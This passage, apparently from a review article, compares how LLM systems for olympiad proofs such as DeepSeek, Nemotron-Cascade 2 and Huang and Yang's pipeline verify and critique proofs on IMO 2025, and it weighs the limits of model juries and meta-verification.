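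Some of the gap may also come from disagreement about partial credit, because the jury didn't have the official marking scheme. Two problems are too few to distinguish this from a failure to detect errors.

The warning still applies to any system in which one model confirms another's judgement. The jury came from three companies other than NVIDIA, so without the official marks, its agreement with the verifier would have looked like strong support. The same jury decided which of the 300 audited proofs were correct. If it overlooked flaws there too, the contest panel's true rate of wrong acceptances could be higher than 1.1%. A meta-verifier could also overlook the errors in the flawed proof. Even if it noticed them, DeepSeek's scoring rules would require it to give full marks to a critique that found none.

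The verifier did rank later work sensibly. Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue after the contest, and after nearly eight and a half hours it produced a better solution to Problem 6. The verifier scored this solution above the submitted proof but didn't accept it. Human mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave it 4 points out of 7, three more than the submitted proof. The extra search used another 610 million tokens, compared with the 707 million used to find all six submitted proofs.

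### How much credit meta-verification can take

Systems that treat critiques differently can be roughly compared by their results on IMO 2025. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that one of these systems, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters (about 3 billion active at a time), scored 35 out of 42. The model's supervised training included about 410,000 examples of writing proofs and 400,000 of verifying them, with no separate category for judging critiques.

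| System | How it checks critiques | Solved at IMO 2025 | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | Optional review before each revision | Problems 1–5 | The researchers |
| Shao and colleagues | Meta-verifier during training | Problems 1–5 | Mathematical experts |
| Yang and colleagues | No such examples listed in the proof data | Problems 1–5 | A researcher on the project; a language model for Problem 2 |

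All three solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. Six problems are too few to distinguish between them, even if one has a far better verifier. The comparison also doesn't show that meta-verification is unnecessary, because a DeepSeek model wrote the proof examples for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, and the smaller model may have inherited some benefits of DeepSeek's training. The systems also differ in size and computing budget, and the grading was not uniform. For Problem 2, Yang and colleagues used a model grader because the long coordinate calculations would have been hard for a person to check.

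Outside competitions, Google's research agent Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, uses a similar loop of writing, verifying and correcting its work. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits it with producing whole mathematical papers. Aletheia can also look up theorems online, which lets it check whether a cited result exists. Moshkov and colleagues list its parts as a generator, a verifier and a reviser, with no meta-verifier.

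Other parts of these systems also affect scores. In one of NVIDIA's tests, 256 first-round attempts per problem by the reinforcement-learning version earned 139 of 210 points on 30 problems, according to the outside jury. Adding the fine-tuned version as a second generator, with 128 attempts by the first and 64 by the second, raised the score to 159 with slightly fewer tokens and no change to how the system handled critiques.

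The contest results are good evidence that generating many proofs, criticising them and revising them works. They don't show how much checking the critiques contributes, because none of these projects reports contest runs that differ only in whether the critiques were checked. Huang and Yang's pipeline would be the easiest place to test this, since its review of the bug report is optional and needs no training. Researchers could run the pipeline with and without the review at the same token budget and have people grade the proofs. The 200 previously unpublished olympiad-level problems that Moshkov and colleagues wrote and released would be a far more sensitive test than the six in a single IMO.
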